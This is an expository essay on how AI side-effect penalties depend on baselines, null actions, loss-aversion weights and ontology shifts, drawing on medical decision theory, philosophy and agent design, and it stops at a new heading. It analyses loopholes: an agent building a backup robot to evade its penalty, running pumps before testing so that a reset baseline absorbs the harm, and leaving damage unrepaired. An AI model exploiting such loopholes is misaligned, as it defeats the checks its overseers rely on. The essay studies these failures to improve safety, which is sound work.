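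But once damage has occurred, resetting the baseline makes the agent less willing to repair it. Suppose a feature is 2 below its original baseline, and repairing it would lower another feature by 1.5. With λ = 2 and the original baseline, leaving the damage scores −4 and repairing it scores −3, so the agent repairs it. After a reset, leaving the damage scores 0 and repairing it scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent leaves it. A designer who wants the agent to avoid causing damage and to repair any it does cause therefore has a reason to keep the original baseline, at least for that damage.

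The same arithmetic applies to gambles. O'Donoghue and Sprenger retell the economist Paul Samuelson's story of offering a colleague a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such bets. With λ = 2.5, a single bet scores 100 − 125 = −25, so two bets scored separately come to −50. If the colleague looks only at the combined result of two bets, he has a quarter chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100 and a quarter chance of losing $200. That scores 100 + 50 − 125 = 25. Over 100 bets, the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand. How broadly someone groups outcomes before scoring them is called bracketing, and O'Donoghue and Sprenger point out that the theory doesn't specify it.

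New York taxi drivers may count gains and losses one day at a time. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, recount a finding from 1997 that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. One explanation is that each driver has a daily earnings target and counts a shortfall as a loss. On a good day he reaches the target early, and further dollars then count for less. A driver who pooled his earnings over the month would do better to work long on good days and go home early on bad ones.

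The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Blow and Crawford reanalysed a later set of taxi data driver by driver and found that targets for hours mattered more than targets for earnings. Models with targets predicted better than standard models for a significant fraction of drivers, but neither kind was clearly better overall. Blow and Crawford add that earlier applications all assumed, without testing, that people value each good separately. They also prove that a model with targets can fit virtually any behaviour unless the researcher can predict the targets independently.

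### Persons as the units

A moral philosopher might say that the designer who counted by household was nearly right, because the proper units are persons. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism, which ranks acts by total welfare, takes a way of choosing that suits one person and applies it to a whole society. A person can sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist's to avoid months of toothache, because she gets the benefit herself. But the western household gets nothing from the eastern household's fish. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there are only individual people with their own lives, and no larger social being that makes a sacrifice for its own good. Philosophers call this idea the *separateness of persons*.

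It gives the designer a principled rule: let gains and losses cancel within a life but not between lives. This is a much better reason for choosing features than any from logic or physics. The rule would also require splitting the village's households into individual people. If the eastern household's gain of 3 consists of 5 more fish for the father and 2 fewer for his daughter, and the western loss falls on one person, then opening the gate makes two people worse off and the score drops from −1 to 5 − 4 − 4 = −3.

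However, the rule doesn't protect the separate parts of one person's life. The robot on the riverbank could fell Vera's orchard without asking her if it left her a greenhouse worth slightly more to her. A designer who objects has to give the orchard its own feature. The separateness of persons doesn't determine which of Vera's possessions need their own features, or whether to measure her situation by her welfare, options or entitlements.

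Counting by person also protects people less than Rawls or Nozick wanted. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss Billy, a healthy man who walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each receives a different organ. They argue that if the default is that everyone's present state of health continues, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. An agent that only minimises harm will therefore spare him.

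But the λ formula also counts gains. Compared with a world in which the hospital leaves Billy alone, killing him gains five lives and loses one, so it scores 5 − λ. With λ = 2 the score is 3, so the agent kills him even though it counts every person separately. Only a λ above 5 would save him, and the threshold would be higher if his organs could save more people. Nozick treated rights as constraints on what anyone may do, and no finite weight in a sum can act as such a constraint.

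### Weighing only the total

Another designer might apply λ once, to the change in total value. The score is then v(G − L), and a merger or split that leaves the total the same does not affect it.

This removes much more than the dependence on grain. A higher total always gets a higher score, whatever λ is, so an agent that knows the results of its acts ranks those acts exactly as it would with λ = 1. The agent at the dam would ruin one household whenever the others gained even slightly more than that household lost, and it would also kill Billy.

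λ still matters when the agent is uncertain. An even chance of raising the total by 3 or lowering it by 2 scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 with λ = 2, so the agent declines a gamble that would raise the total on average. This might suit a designer who mainly fears large losses for the village as a whole. It doesn't protect any particular villager. The dependence on time also remains, because if the total falls by 2 and then rises by 3, the score still depends on whether the agent resets the baseline in between.

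Some people would accept these drawbacks in public decisions. Strzalecki reports that, in medicine, Mueller and Pearl insist that a policymaker must use λ = 1, though an individual patient may use a higher λ for herself. For the village, their position would mean opening the gate and leaving another institution to compensate the western household.

### Choosing the grain openly

The remaining option is to accept that choosing features partly decides whose gains may make up for whose losses, and to make that choice openly. The designer would publish which features the agent merges and which it keeps separate, and defend the list as one defends a tax or a planning rule.

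Beckers and colleagues sketch a scheme of this kind for groups. They compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. In one, all the victims belong to a single identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans, and in the other, the victims are random. Most people would feel quite differently about the two policies, but adding up harms person by person gives the same result for both, as does the λ formula if the gains are also the same.

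Their scheme adds up everyone's harm and adds a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than β. Suppose β is 10 and each of the fishing village's 40 households is listed as its own group. If one household loses 20 and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 0.5. That household's loss exceeds the average by 19.5, so the penalty applies. If 20 households lose 1 each, the total and the average are the same, but there is no penalty. A large enough α makes the agent prefer any policy that avoids such concentrated harm to one that doesn't. If every available policy incurs the penalty, the agent ranks them by total harm alone.

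A drawback of the open approach is that somebody has to draw up the list in advance. Beckers and colleagues note that the group in need of protection may not be one of the usual ones. A new motorway may do the most harm to a mixed middle-class neighbourhood that nobody would have thought to list. People also have reasons to lobby over the list once they know what it does. The western household will want its own feature, while the eastern household will prefer a village total. Listing everything separately doesn't avoid the argument, because it favours whoever wants nothing to happen. Splitting down to particles would also make every act look equally disruptive again.

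The designer can at least tell which decisions call for a judgement. With λ = 2, the village has to settle whether to count by household before the agent can decide about the gate, because the gain of 3 is between one and two times the loss of 2. If the eastern household stood to gain 5 fish instead, opening the gate would score 5 − 4 = 1 by household and 5 − 2 = 3 by village, so the two designers would agree on opening it without settling how to count.

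## What counts as doing nothing

Keeping the dam's gate shut scored 0 because the baseline was each household's catch with the gate shut. Suppose instead that the gate had been open for years and the designer had used the catch with the gate open as the baseline. Shutting it would give the western household 2 more fish a day and the eastern household 3 fewer, which scores 2 − 6 = −4 with λ = 2. The agent that counts by household therefore leaves the gate as it finds it, whether open or shut.

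Statisticians have argued about this kind of dependence mostly in medicine, where doctors promise to do no harm and trials supply the numbers.

### Which drug came first

Strzalecki calls a utility function "Hippocratic" if it counts a death caused by switching treatments λ times. In his case of the old and new drugs, which save 10% and 20% of patients, let P be the share whom only the old drug would save. The share whom only the new drug would save must then be 10% + P, so the expected advantage of prescribing the new drug is

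(10% + P) − λP = 10% + (1 − λ)P.

The advantage reaches zero when λ = 1 + 10%/P. P can't exceed 10%, because the old drug saves no more people than that.

| Share whom only the old drug saves (P) | λ above which the agent keeps the old drug |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 8% (responses to the two drugs are independent) | 2.25 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 0% | none: it always switches |

An agent with λ below 2 prescribes the new drug whatever P is. For a higher λ, the choice depends on P.

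Strzalecki then compares four decision problems with two compounds, A and B. He gives no survival rate for untreated patients, so suppose that 10% recover without any drug, that A also saves 10%, and that B saves 20%. Also suppose that λ = 3, that responses are independent, and that the patient in problem 4 will certainly take A if the doctor prescribes nothing.

| Problem | Default | Alternative | Advantage of the alternative | Choice |
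|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, discovered first | B | 18% − 24% = −6% | A |
| 2 | B, discovered first | A | 8% − 54% = −46% | B |
| 3 | no treatment | B | 18% − 24% = −6% | no treatment |
| 4 | no treatment, so the patient takes A | B | 18% − 24% = −6% | no treatment, so the patient takes A |

Problems 1 and 2 differ only in which option is labeled the "default", and the prescription changes with the label. Problems 1, 3 and 4 have the same numbers, so the formula must treat them alike, although many people would not. Strzalecki hopes that even someone who accepts λ in problem 3 would prescribe B to the patient who will otherwise buy A over the counter, and asks what makes that case different.

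It can be reasonable to favour an established drug, because doctors have usually seen more trials of it and a new one may have side effects that take years to appear. Strzalecki wants researchers to model this uncertainty explicitly and keep it out of λ. Another reason he mentions is that a family may find it easier to sue a hospital over a patient who died after treatment than over one who died without it. A hospital that set λ by the cost of lawsuits would take its definition of "doing nothing" from the courts, and would withhold B in both problems 3 and 4.

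He repairs this by defining the utility function over the compounds themselves. A death that A would have prevented then counts λ times, whichever compound came first. The agent prescribes A in both problems 1 and 2, and its choices are complete and transitive. But it still prescribes the drug that saves fewer people. History was a poor reason for favouring A, and the agent now favours it because of a chemical difference that nobody has any reason to care about.

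### Why anyone would want λ

Most of the proposals that Strzalecki criticises take no treatment as the default. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) begin *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* with the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless the driver turns it towards one. They note that of two patients who die after the same treatment, one might have died anyway while the other was killed by the treatment. A utility function that depends only on the treatment and the outcome assigns the same value to both deaths. Their function assigns a larger loss, relative to not treating, to the death that the treatment caused.

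Since trials don't reveal P, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the policy whose worst possible shortfall against some comparison policy is smallest. The choice of comparison policy introduces another default. With λ = 3, the new drug's advantage lies somewhere between −10% (if P is 10%) and +10% (if P is 0). If the comparison policy is never to switch, switching could fall short by 10 points and staying can't fall short at all, so the method keeps the old drug. If the comparison policy is always to switch, the method picks the new one. If it is an ideal policy that knows P, the two drugs tie. When they applied the method to an invasive heart examination, the recommended rules varied substantially with the utility function and the comparison policy.

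*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) explains why a patient might care about P. Suppose 10% of patients die in a trial whether or not they get a drug. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save the 10% who would have died without it and kill a different 10%. If it also relieves pain for a while, everyone would take it in the first case, but people with mild pain would avoid it in the second.

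They also show that P can sometimes be determined. In their main example, a trial finds that 49% of both men and women survive with a drug and 21% without it. A survey then records what happens when patients choose for themselves whether to take it. The example assumes that the drug works the same whether a patient chose it or a trial assigned it.

- Of the men, 70% survive when they choose. Only 21% would survive without the drug, so it must save at least 49%. No more than 49% survive on it, so it saves exactly 49%. The net benefit is 28%, which means that it kills the remaining 21%.
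- Any woman whom the drug would save either took it and survived or avoided it and died. These groups make up 28% of women. The net benefit is also 28%, so the drug kills none of them.

The drug scores 28% for women whatever λ is. It scores 49% − λ × 21% for men, which is negative when λ exceeds about 2.33.

### More deaths

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Their simplest argument is that the standard rule maximises the expected number of recoveries, so any rule that departs from it produces fewer. With λ = 3, a doctor would withhold the drug from all the men, and 28 more in every hundred would die. Sarvet and Stensrud make the same objection in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023).

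*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine – an alternative perspective"* (2024) adds that Mueller and Pearl used the survey in only one of the two analyses they compared. The example supports this point. The figures imply that every man who would avoid the drug would die if he took it, and that every man who would choose it would die without it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose, and follows his answer, saves 70% of them. The standard rule recommends this, without any λ, once it takes the men's answers into account.

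Extra deaths don't refute someone who accepts them in order to avoid killing. Beckers and colleagues describe the standard rule as the special case with no additional aversion to harm, so the dispute is partly about how much aversion to have. But there has to be a reason to accept the extra deaths. Avoiding killing a patient who would have recovered if left alone may be one, but sticking with the drug that chemists happened to find first is not.

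*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows how absurd the consequences can look. A player has a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. If the results are independent, then on average, in 42 cases, switching saves 6 players and kills 5. With λ = 2, each death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, so switching scores 6 − 10 = −4 and the agent recommends the deadlier gun.

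Gelman and Mikhaeil keep λ but apply it later. They first calculate each player's chance of survival, which rises from 5/6 to 6/7 for everybody, so nobody loses. Like merging features, this lets the good and bad spins cancel before λ applies. They contrast the guns with two snakebite antidotes. One fails for the sixth of people who have one genetic condition, and the other fails for the seventh who have a different one. The proportions are the same, but switching antidotes would kill particular people, so λ applies to them.

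Koch and colleagues reply that the original calculation isn't absurd in every setting. They apply the numbers from the revolver example to a judge who can release an arrestee or demand bail. Out of 42 cases, bail prevents a new arrest in 6 and causes a new arrest in 5. A judge who thinks the state needs a stronger justification for using coercion than for refraining from it may well choose release. They also object that the remedy is ambiguous, because the same table of payoffs can be written as a comparison of probabilities or as a product of them, and the two versions lead to different choices of gun.

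Their judge's default is release, which has some moral standing because it leaves the arrestee alone. Neither revolver leaves the player alone. The two examples are compatible because λ requires a default that deserves protection.

Treating outcomes as pure chance doesn't by itself eliminate P either. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which chance remains even after all causes are known. In these models, if no hidden cause affects the outcome, the results under two treatments are independent. For Strzalecki's drugs, that gives P = 10% × 80% = 8%, and the choice still flips at 2.25.

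### What a trial can settle

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out which loss functions an agent can use without knowing how the same person would have fared under two treatments. They assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome. The data then determine the difference in expected loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is *additive*. An additive loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and the outcome under one option, plus a term that is the same for every decision. The drug formula illustrates this, since P drops out of 10% + (1 − λ)P only when λ = 1.

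With two options, an additive loss amounts to an ordinary one. Suppose it includes a term w for how the untaken option would have turned out. Then

w(untaken) = [w(old) + w(new)] − w(taken).

The bracket is the same whatever the doctor does, so only the outcome of the option taken affects the ranking.

Additive losses can express more when there are three or more options. Koch and Imai imagine a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. The loss can include a regret for each milder option that would also have prevented a crime, and trial data are enough to estimate it. It can't include an extra penalty for releasing someone who offends but wouldn't have under supervision, because that penalty depends on the same person's outcomes under two options. So an agent can still compare its act with alternatives, but it must give up the kind of asymmetry that λ was meant to express.

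Koch and colleagues connect this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. An agent with λ can satisfy these axioms if it ranks complete lists of what would happen under each act. Adding an axiom that the agent is indifferent to everything that would have happened under other acts leaves only ordinary utility functions. Adding instead a weaker axiom, that the agent is indifferent to how the outcomes of different acts are correlated, leaves the additive utility functions.

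Preferences can form a cycle when each comparison treats the other option as the default. In one example, three treatments each produce one of three health scores with equal probability. Treatment a gives 2, 4 or 9, b gives 1, 6 or 8, and c gives 3, 5 or 7. If the results are independent, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9. An agent that always switches to the likelier winner would keep cycling through the treatments forever.

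A λ above 1.25 stops the cycle, because every switch then scores at most 5/9 − λ × 4/9, which is negative. But the agent then stays with whichever treatment it started on. Koch and colleagues avoid cycles by fixing the full list of options in advance, but the choice between a and b may then depend on c even when c isn't available.

### Undisturbed motion

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has pointed out that many laws of physics come in two parts. Inertial laws describe how things behave if left alone, and laws of deviation describe how influences change that behaviour. Physicists have drawn the line between the two in different places, so physics may not supply a single default for what a thing does when nothing acts on it.

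| Case | Aristotle | Newton | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the floor | undisturbed | as if undisturbed, since the forces on it cancel | disturbed: the floor keeps pushing it out of free fall |
| A vase falls (ignoring the air) | undisturbed: heavy things naturally move down | disturbed by gravity | undisturbed |
| A probe coasts through empty space | something has to keep it moving | undisturbed | undisturbed |

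Suppose a robot holding a vase is ordered to let everything follow its undisturbed course. In general relativity, an object's undisturbed course is free fall, so holding the vase counts as interference and the robot would have to let go to follow the order.

The baselines that designers use are predictions of what would happen if the robot did nothing, so they only need to be correct. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict that a vase dropped from one metre will hit the floor after about 0.45 seconds, so either gives the same baseline. A baseline also doesn't require an inertial law. Conway's Game of Life has none, since a single rule governs every cell, but the SafeLife tests could still run the grid without the agent. A physical robot is harder to leave out of the prediction, because a robot that does nothing is still there and may be holding the vase.

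### No signal, last signal, handover

The null action depends on which variables the designer uses to describe the machine's actions, because a command of zero means something different in each. If the robot's arm takes commands as joint torques, zero switches off the force in its motors, so the arm sags and the vase may fall. If it takes commands as velocities, zero keeps the arm where it is. If it takes commands as positions, zero sends the arm to whichever posture its maker defined as zero.

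Control engineers face a practical version of this choice when a message to a machine gets lost. The machine can apply no input or repeat the last one. In "To Zero or to Hold Control Inputs With Lossy Links?" (2009), Luca Schenato compared these strategies mathematically and found that neither is better in general, even for very simple systems.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second along a straight road, 150 metres before a bend. If doing nothing means sending no signal, the car coasts straight ahead and leaves the road after a little over 5 seconds. If it means repeating the last signal, the car holds its speed and leaves the road after exactly 5. If it means handing over to the driver, and the driver needs 8 seconds to take the wheel, something still has to steer until then, so the designer also has to specify a null action for the handover.

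With a badly chosen null action, an agent can also count harmful behaviour as an improvement. Suppose the coasting car would hit two pedestrians at the bend. Relative to that baseline, swerving into only one of them spares the other and injures nobody who would otherwise have escaped, so an agent counts the swerve as a pure gain whatever its λ. If the null action were a controlled stop on the hard shoulder, the same swerve would count as a loss. Most designers would sensibly choose the stop because its results are acceptable, so they must judge what matters on the road before they can use the baseline to define harm.

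### When somebody else would have done it

The comparison can fail even if the null action is clear. Stuart Armstrong noticed that this can happen when two machines back each other up. Suppose two robots have orders to drain a pond, and each will finish the job alone if the other stops. Each compares the actual world with the world in which it did nothing. The pond is empty either way, so each robot's penalty is close to zero, although together they have destroyed the pond. A single robot would have incurred the full penalty, but it could avoid this by first building a second robot to take over if it stopped, provided that building the robot adds little to its penalty.

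The natural remedy is to compare the actual world with one in which neither robot acts. This restores the penalty but gives neither robot a reason to stop, because if one refuses, the other drains the pond anyway and the measured loss is the same. The remedy works only if the two robots choose together, as a single agent.

The designer also has to decide whose choices to treat as fixed, and whether a machine caused a loss depends partly on that decision. In Strzalecki's problem 4, the patient plays the part of the second robot and takes A if the doctor prescribes nothing. One could defend different answers in problems 3 and 4 by saying that λ should protect people from medicine, whoever administers it. The baseline would then be a world in which the doctor prescribes nothing and the patient takes nothing, so taking A would also count as an intervention. That view is reasonable, but it treats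 the patient's own decision as part of the treatment. Another designer might say that adults' decisions about their own bodies are part of the world as the doctor finds it.

### What developers have written down

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls refusal a "null action," whether Claude stays passive or explains why it won't do something. It argues that Claude can always obey all of its absolute prohibitions at once by refusing, since they restrict only Claude's own actions. It also acknowledges that refusing has downsides.

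Refusing to continue in the middle of a job may not leave things as they were. If an agent stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, doctors may be unable to find records in either system. The constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. That advice is sound, and it shows that the constitution's null action is a rule about permitted conduct rather than a baseline for measuring losses.

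A 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, added a section on side effects, meaning effects on the world beyond directly achieving the goal. Under that section, models should limit harmful side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse. Whether an effect counts as a side effect depends on how the user described the goal. Deleting old drafts may be part of the task if a user asks for "a tidy folder", but it is a side effect if she asks for "the same files in alphabetical order".

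Both documents use everyday terms such as files, money, messages and permission. Neither contains a list of features, a λ or a formal baseline, so the model has to infer from the request and its context what the person would count as leaving things alone.

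## What happens to the baseline when the agent's model changes

An agent that keeps learning for months may come to describe the world in new terms, while its baseline is still described in the old ones. An *ontological shift* is a change in which features or states an agent's model contains, not just in its beliefs about their values. If a heating controller learns that the boiler is off, it changes a belief. If it learns that the boiler has a high and a low setting, its ontology has changed, because "the boiler is on" no longer picks out one state.

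Most discussions of such shifts are about goals. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four others, with "carbon atom" as a basic kind of thing. When the AI discovers nuclei, carbon atoms are no longer basic in its new model. The common-sense fix is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons, but according to the article, there is no known general formula that would lead an AI to do this. An agent that avoids losses has to translate both its goals and its baseline into the new model.

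### Four kinds of shift

In a *refinement*, one old state becomes several. For example, "carbon" splits into carbon-12 and the heavier carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds. The article points out that chemistry can't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts for the AI's purposes, because that depends on what the diamonds were for.

In a *merger*, several old states become one. Suppose an agent looks after a lake that had 30 ducks of one species and 20 of another, and now has 25 of each. The agent counts a loss of 5 and a gain of 5, which scores 5 − 10 = −5 when losses count double (λ = 2). If it then learns that the two species are the males and females of a single species, it counts 50 ducks before and 50 after, which scores 0.

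The *discovery of a new feature* occurs when the agent finds something its model had left out, such as a colourless gas that its pumps give off. Mathematically this is also a refinement, since every old state splits according to how much gas there is. But the old records may not limit the amount of gas at all, whereas a record of "carbon" narrows the new state down to a few isotopes.

*Elimination* occurs when a supposed feature turns out not to exist. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of medieval programmers who believe witches cause disease and build a machine to fight it by eradicating witches. Once the machine learns about bacteria, nothing in its new model corresponds to a witch. Pärnpuu finds it hard to justify treating the move from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases" as a translation.

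Not everybody accepts that elimination is a separate problem. In the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, a later essay by TurnTrout, one reader argues that no ontological change occurs without a translation. Another asks what an AI would have to do in the real world to preserve the happiness of ghosts, for people who believe in them and care whether they are happy. A translation that matches old states to new ones by what they predict would probably turn "the ghosts are restless" into "the floorboards are creaking". An agent could then meet the translated goal by nailing down the floorboards, which is surely not what the believers wanted.

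### A corridor with one more cell

In 2011, De Blanc proposed a way to construct such translations for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent makes an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, lists the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

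The method looks for two *translation maps*, which assign states of one ontology to states of the other, possibly with probabilities. The map φ runs from new states to old ones, and φ⁻¹ runs from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can be used to make the other's predictions. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. A₀φ should also be close to A₁, so that both models predict nearly the same observations.

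De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q,

D(p ‖ q) = sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes.

It is zero when q equals p, and infinite when q rules out something that can happen under p. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then searches for the pair of maps that minimizes

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

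De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the last two terms. The extra maps seem to be a mistake, because with them the matrices have the wrong sizes to multiply, and his verbal explanation matches the version above.

He tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. These are the best maps he found:

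| New cell | Old cell, by φ | Old cell | New cell, by φ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 (0.014), 2 (0.715) or 3 (0.270) |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 1 (0.001), 3 (0.283) or 4 (0.715) |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | | |

The shift preserves the goal. New cell 5 translates into old cell 4, the old right end, so it has a utility of 1. Every other new cell has a utility of 0.

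### Why a baseline needs the other map

A utility function on old states needs only φ. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it translates into:

U(new state) = sum of φ(old state given new state) · U(old state).

Every new state gets a value this way, even when several share one old counterpart. If "the boiler is on" was worth 1, then "on high" and "on low" are both worth 1, so nobody has to choose which one inherits the value.

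The baseline is a state in the agent's old model. To compare it with states in the new model, the agent needs φ⁻¹ to translate it. After a refinement, several new states correspond to the old one. For example, suppose the baseline is "the boiler is on" and the new model has separate states for low and high. The agent can't tell from the baseline whether turning the boiler down to low would be a change.

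Old cell 2 in the corridor has three candidate new cells, and the criterion forces at least some of this spread. A step left from new cell 4 leads to new cell 3. In the old model, the same step leads from old cell 3 to old cell 2. If old cell 2 translated only into new cell 2, the old model would assign zero probability to arriving in new cell 3, and the divergence would be infinite. The maps can predict well only if φ⁻¹ spreads old cell 2 over more than one new cell, so the location of anything recorded there becomes uncertain.

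De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of most cells, but in his figures new cell 3 returns to itself with a weight of only 0.276, less than its weight of ending up in cell 2 or cell 4.

Suppose a crate has always stood in new cell 3, and the agent recorded it as standing in old cell 2. When the agent translates this baseline, it gets new cells 1, 2 and 3 with weights of 0.014, 0.715 and 0.270. The crate's expected displacement is then

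2 × 0.014 + 1 × 0.715 + 0 × 0.270 ≈ 0.74 cells,

although nobody has moved it. If the agent pushes the crate into new cell 2, the expected displacement falls to 1 × 0.014 + 1 × 0.270 ≈ 0.28. So a penalty on displacement gives the agent a reason to move a crate that was in the right place all along. And if the search had stopped at a different local optimum, the agent might have had a different baseline.

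### Keeping the old measure

A designer can avoid using φ⁻¹ by keeping the baseline in the old ontology. The agent predicts the effects of its actions with its new model, translates those predictions into the old ontology with φ, and measures change in the old features.

This works well if the new distinctions don't matter. For example, an agent that has to keep a room at 20 °C might learn about molecules. The baseline doesn't pick out any one of the huge number of molecular arrangements that correspond to 20 °C, but the agent doesn't need it to, because it can keep comparing temperatures. Pärnpuu counts the molecular theory of heat among the easy cases, because a *bridge law*, a statement that connects the terms of two theories, links temperature to molecular motion.

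Under this policy, the untouched crate still counts as displaced. New cell 3 translates into old cells 2 and 3 with about equal weight, so the crate's expected displacement from old cell 2 is about 0.5. Pushing it into new cell 2 lowers this to 0. The problem comes from the uncertainty in φ. After a pure refinement, each new state has exactly one old counterpart, so an untouched object never seems to have moved.

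The main drawback of measuring change in the old ontology is that the measure still omits whatever that ontology left out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar write in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) that side effects occur because an agent's actions affect aspects of its surroundings that its model and objective don't cover. They describe a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes pedestrians. If the car's model later gains a feature for whether pedestrians are wet, but the car still measures change in the old features, it will correctly predict that pedestrians get wet but won't count this as a change.

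Keeping the old ontology for predictions as well would be worse. *Ontology identification* describes an AI that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When quantum experiments contradict this, its best remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

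### Translating the baseline and filling the gaps

Alternatively, the agent can move the baseline into the new ontology and estimate whatever the old records lack. Suppose an agent has been running pumps in a valley for a year when it discovers a harmful gas that its model had no feature for. The valley contains 10 units of the gas, and nobody measured it at the start. Cleaning it up would mean forgoing a new project worth 15 units. As before, λ = 2.

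If the pumps produced all the gas, the baseline is 0. Leaving the gas then scores −20 and removing it scores 0, so cleaning up is worth 20. If the gas was there before the agent came, the baseline is 10. Leaving it scores 0 and removing it is a gain of 10, so cleaning up is worth 10. An agent that assigns probability p to having caused all the gas, and 1 − p to having caused none of it, values the clean-up at

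20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p.

This is more than 15 if p is above one half. The choice therefore depends on an estimate about the past, which seems right, and the agent can improve the estimate by studying the pumps. But if the agent just fills in 0 for a gas that has always seeped out of the rock, it will treat the valley's natural state as damage.

Raw records make the guesswork easier. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own list of objects and features as it learns to play unfamiliar computer games. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives the player a picture and a set of actions but doesn't explain the objects, the rules or the goal. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a program that extracts objects from the picture and predicts what each action will do. With the full system, the model completed 20 of the 25 public games,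 and its score for playing as efficiently as a human rose from 1.5% to 78.4%.

The system finds missing distinctions by looking for inconsistent effects. These games aren't random, so the same action on the same type of object in the same context should always have the same effect. Suppose the agent clicked on a door 20 times, and it opened 10 times and stayed shut 10 times. The system estimates the probability of each effect as (1 + number of times it occurred) / (number of possible effects + number of trials). It then divides the entropy of these probabilities by the maximum possible entropy to get a score from 0 (certain) to 1 (completely uncertain). Here both probabilities are 11/22, so the score is 1. If the door opened exactly when the player held a key, splitting the trials by that feature lowers the score to about 0.41 in each group, and the system adopts the new distinction.

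When a prediction fails, the system may revise how it extracts objects from pictures. Because it has stored the original pictures, it can apply the revised method to all of them and check the new model against everything that has happened so far. Courtis and colleagues do this to test the model, but a designer could redescribe an old baseline in the same way. An agent that had kept a photograph of the corridor instead of the entry "crate in cell 2" could look at the photograph again and count the cells.

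Stored observations can't fill every gap. A camera, for example, doesn't record a colourless gas. There are also no observations of a world without the agent. If that world is the baseline, the agent has to redescribe the starting state in its new model and run the model forward from there.

### Setting the baseline afresh

A simpler policy, *re-anchoring*, sets the baseline for a new feature at its value when the agent discovers it. Suppose the agent now knows that its pumps produced all 10 units of gas.

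| Baseline for the gas | Leave the gas and start the project | Clean up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as when the agent began | 15 − 20 = −5 | 0 | Clean up |
| 10, as at the discovery | 15 + 0 = 15 | 10 | Start the project |

Cleaning up costs 15 and is worth 20 against the original baseline but only 10 against the new one, so the agent no longer does it. In general, if repairing damage of size x costs between x and λx, re-anchoring makes an agent leave damage it would otherwise have repaired. Resetting the baseline between the stages of a plan has the same effect, but here the reset happens whenever the agent learns something.

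Some agents re-anchor without anyone having decided that they should. With a stepwise baseline, a new feature's present value automatically becomes the starting point. The agent counts any gas it releases from then on, but treats the gas already in the valley as part of the baseline.

Re-anchoring also gives the agent a reason to act first and investigate later. Suppose the agent hasn't started the pumps yet. Running them would bring 15 units of benefit, but the agent suspects that they would also release 10 units of a gas it has no feature for. If it tests them first and the suspicion is right, running the pumps scores 15 − 20 = −5, so it leaves them off and gets 0. If it runs them first and tests them afterwards, the gas is already in the baseline when the agent starts counting it, so the agent gets 15.

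Still, re-anchoring is reasonable when nobody can reconstruct a feature's past and the agent probably had little effect on it. In those cases, it at least prevents the agent from "repairing" a valley that was always like that. A designer could re-anchor only then, and otherwise set each new feature's baseline to the best estimate of its value on the day the agent started work. That would remove most of the incentive to delay a test.

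### A penalty that stops working

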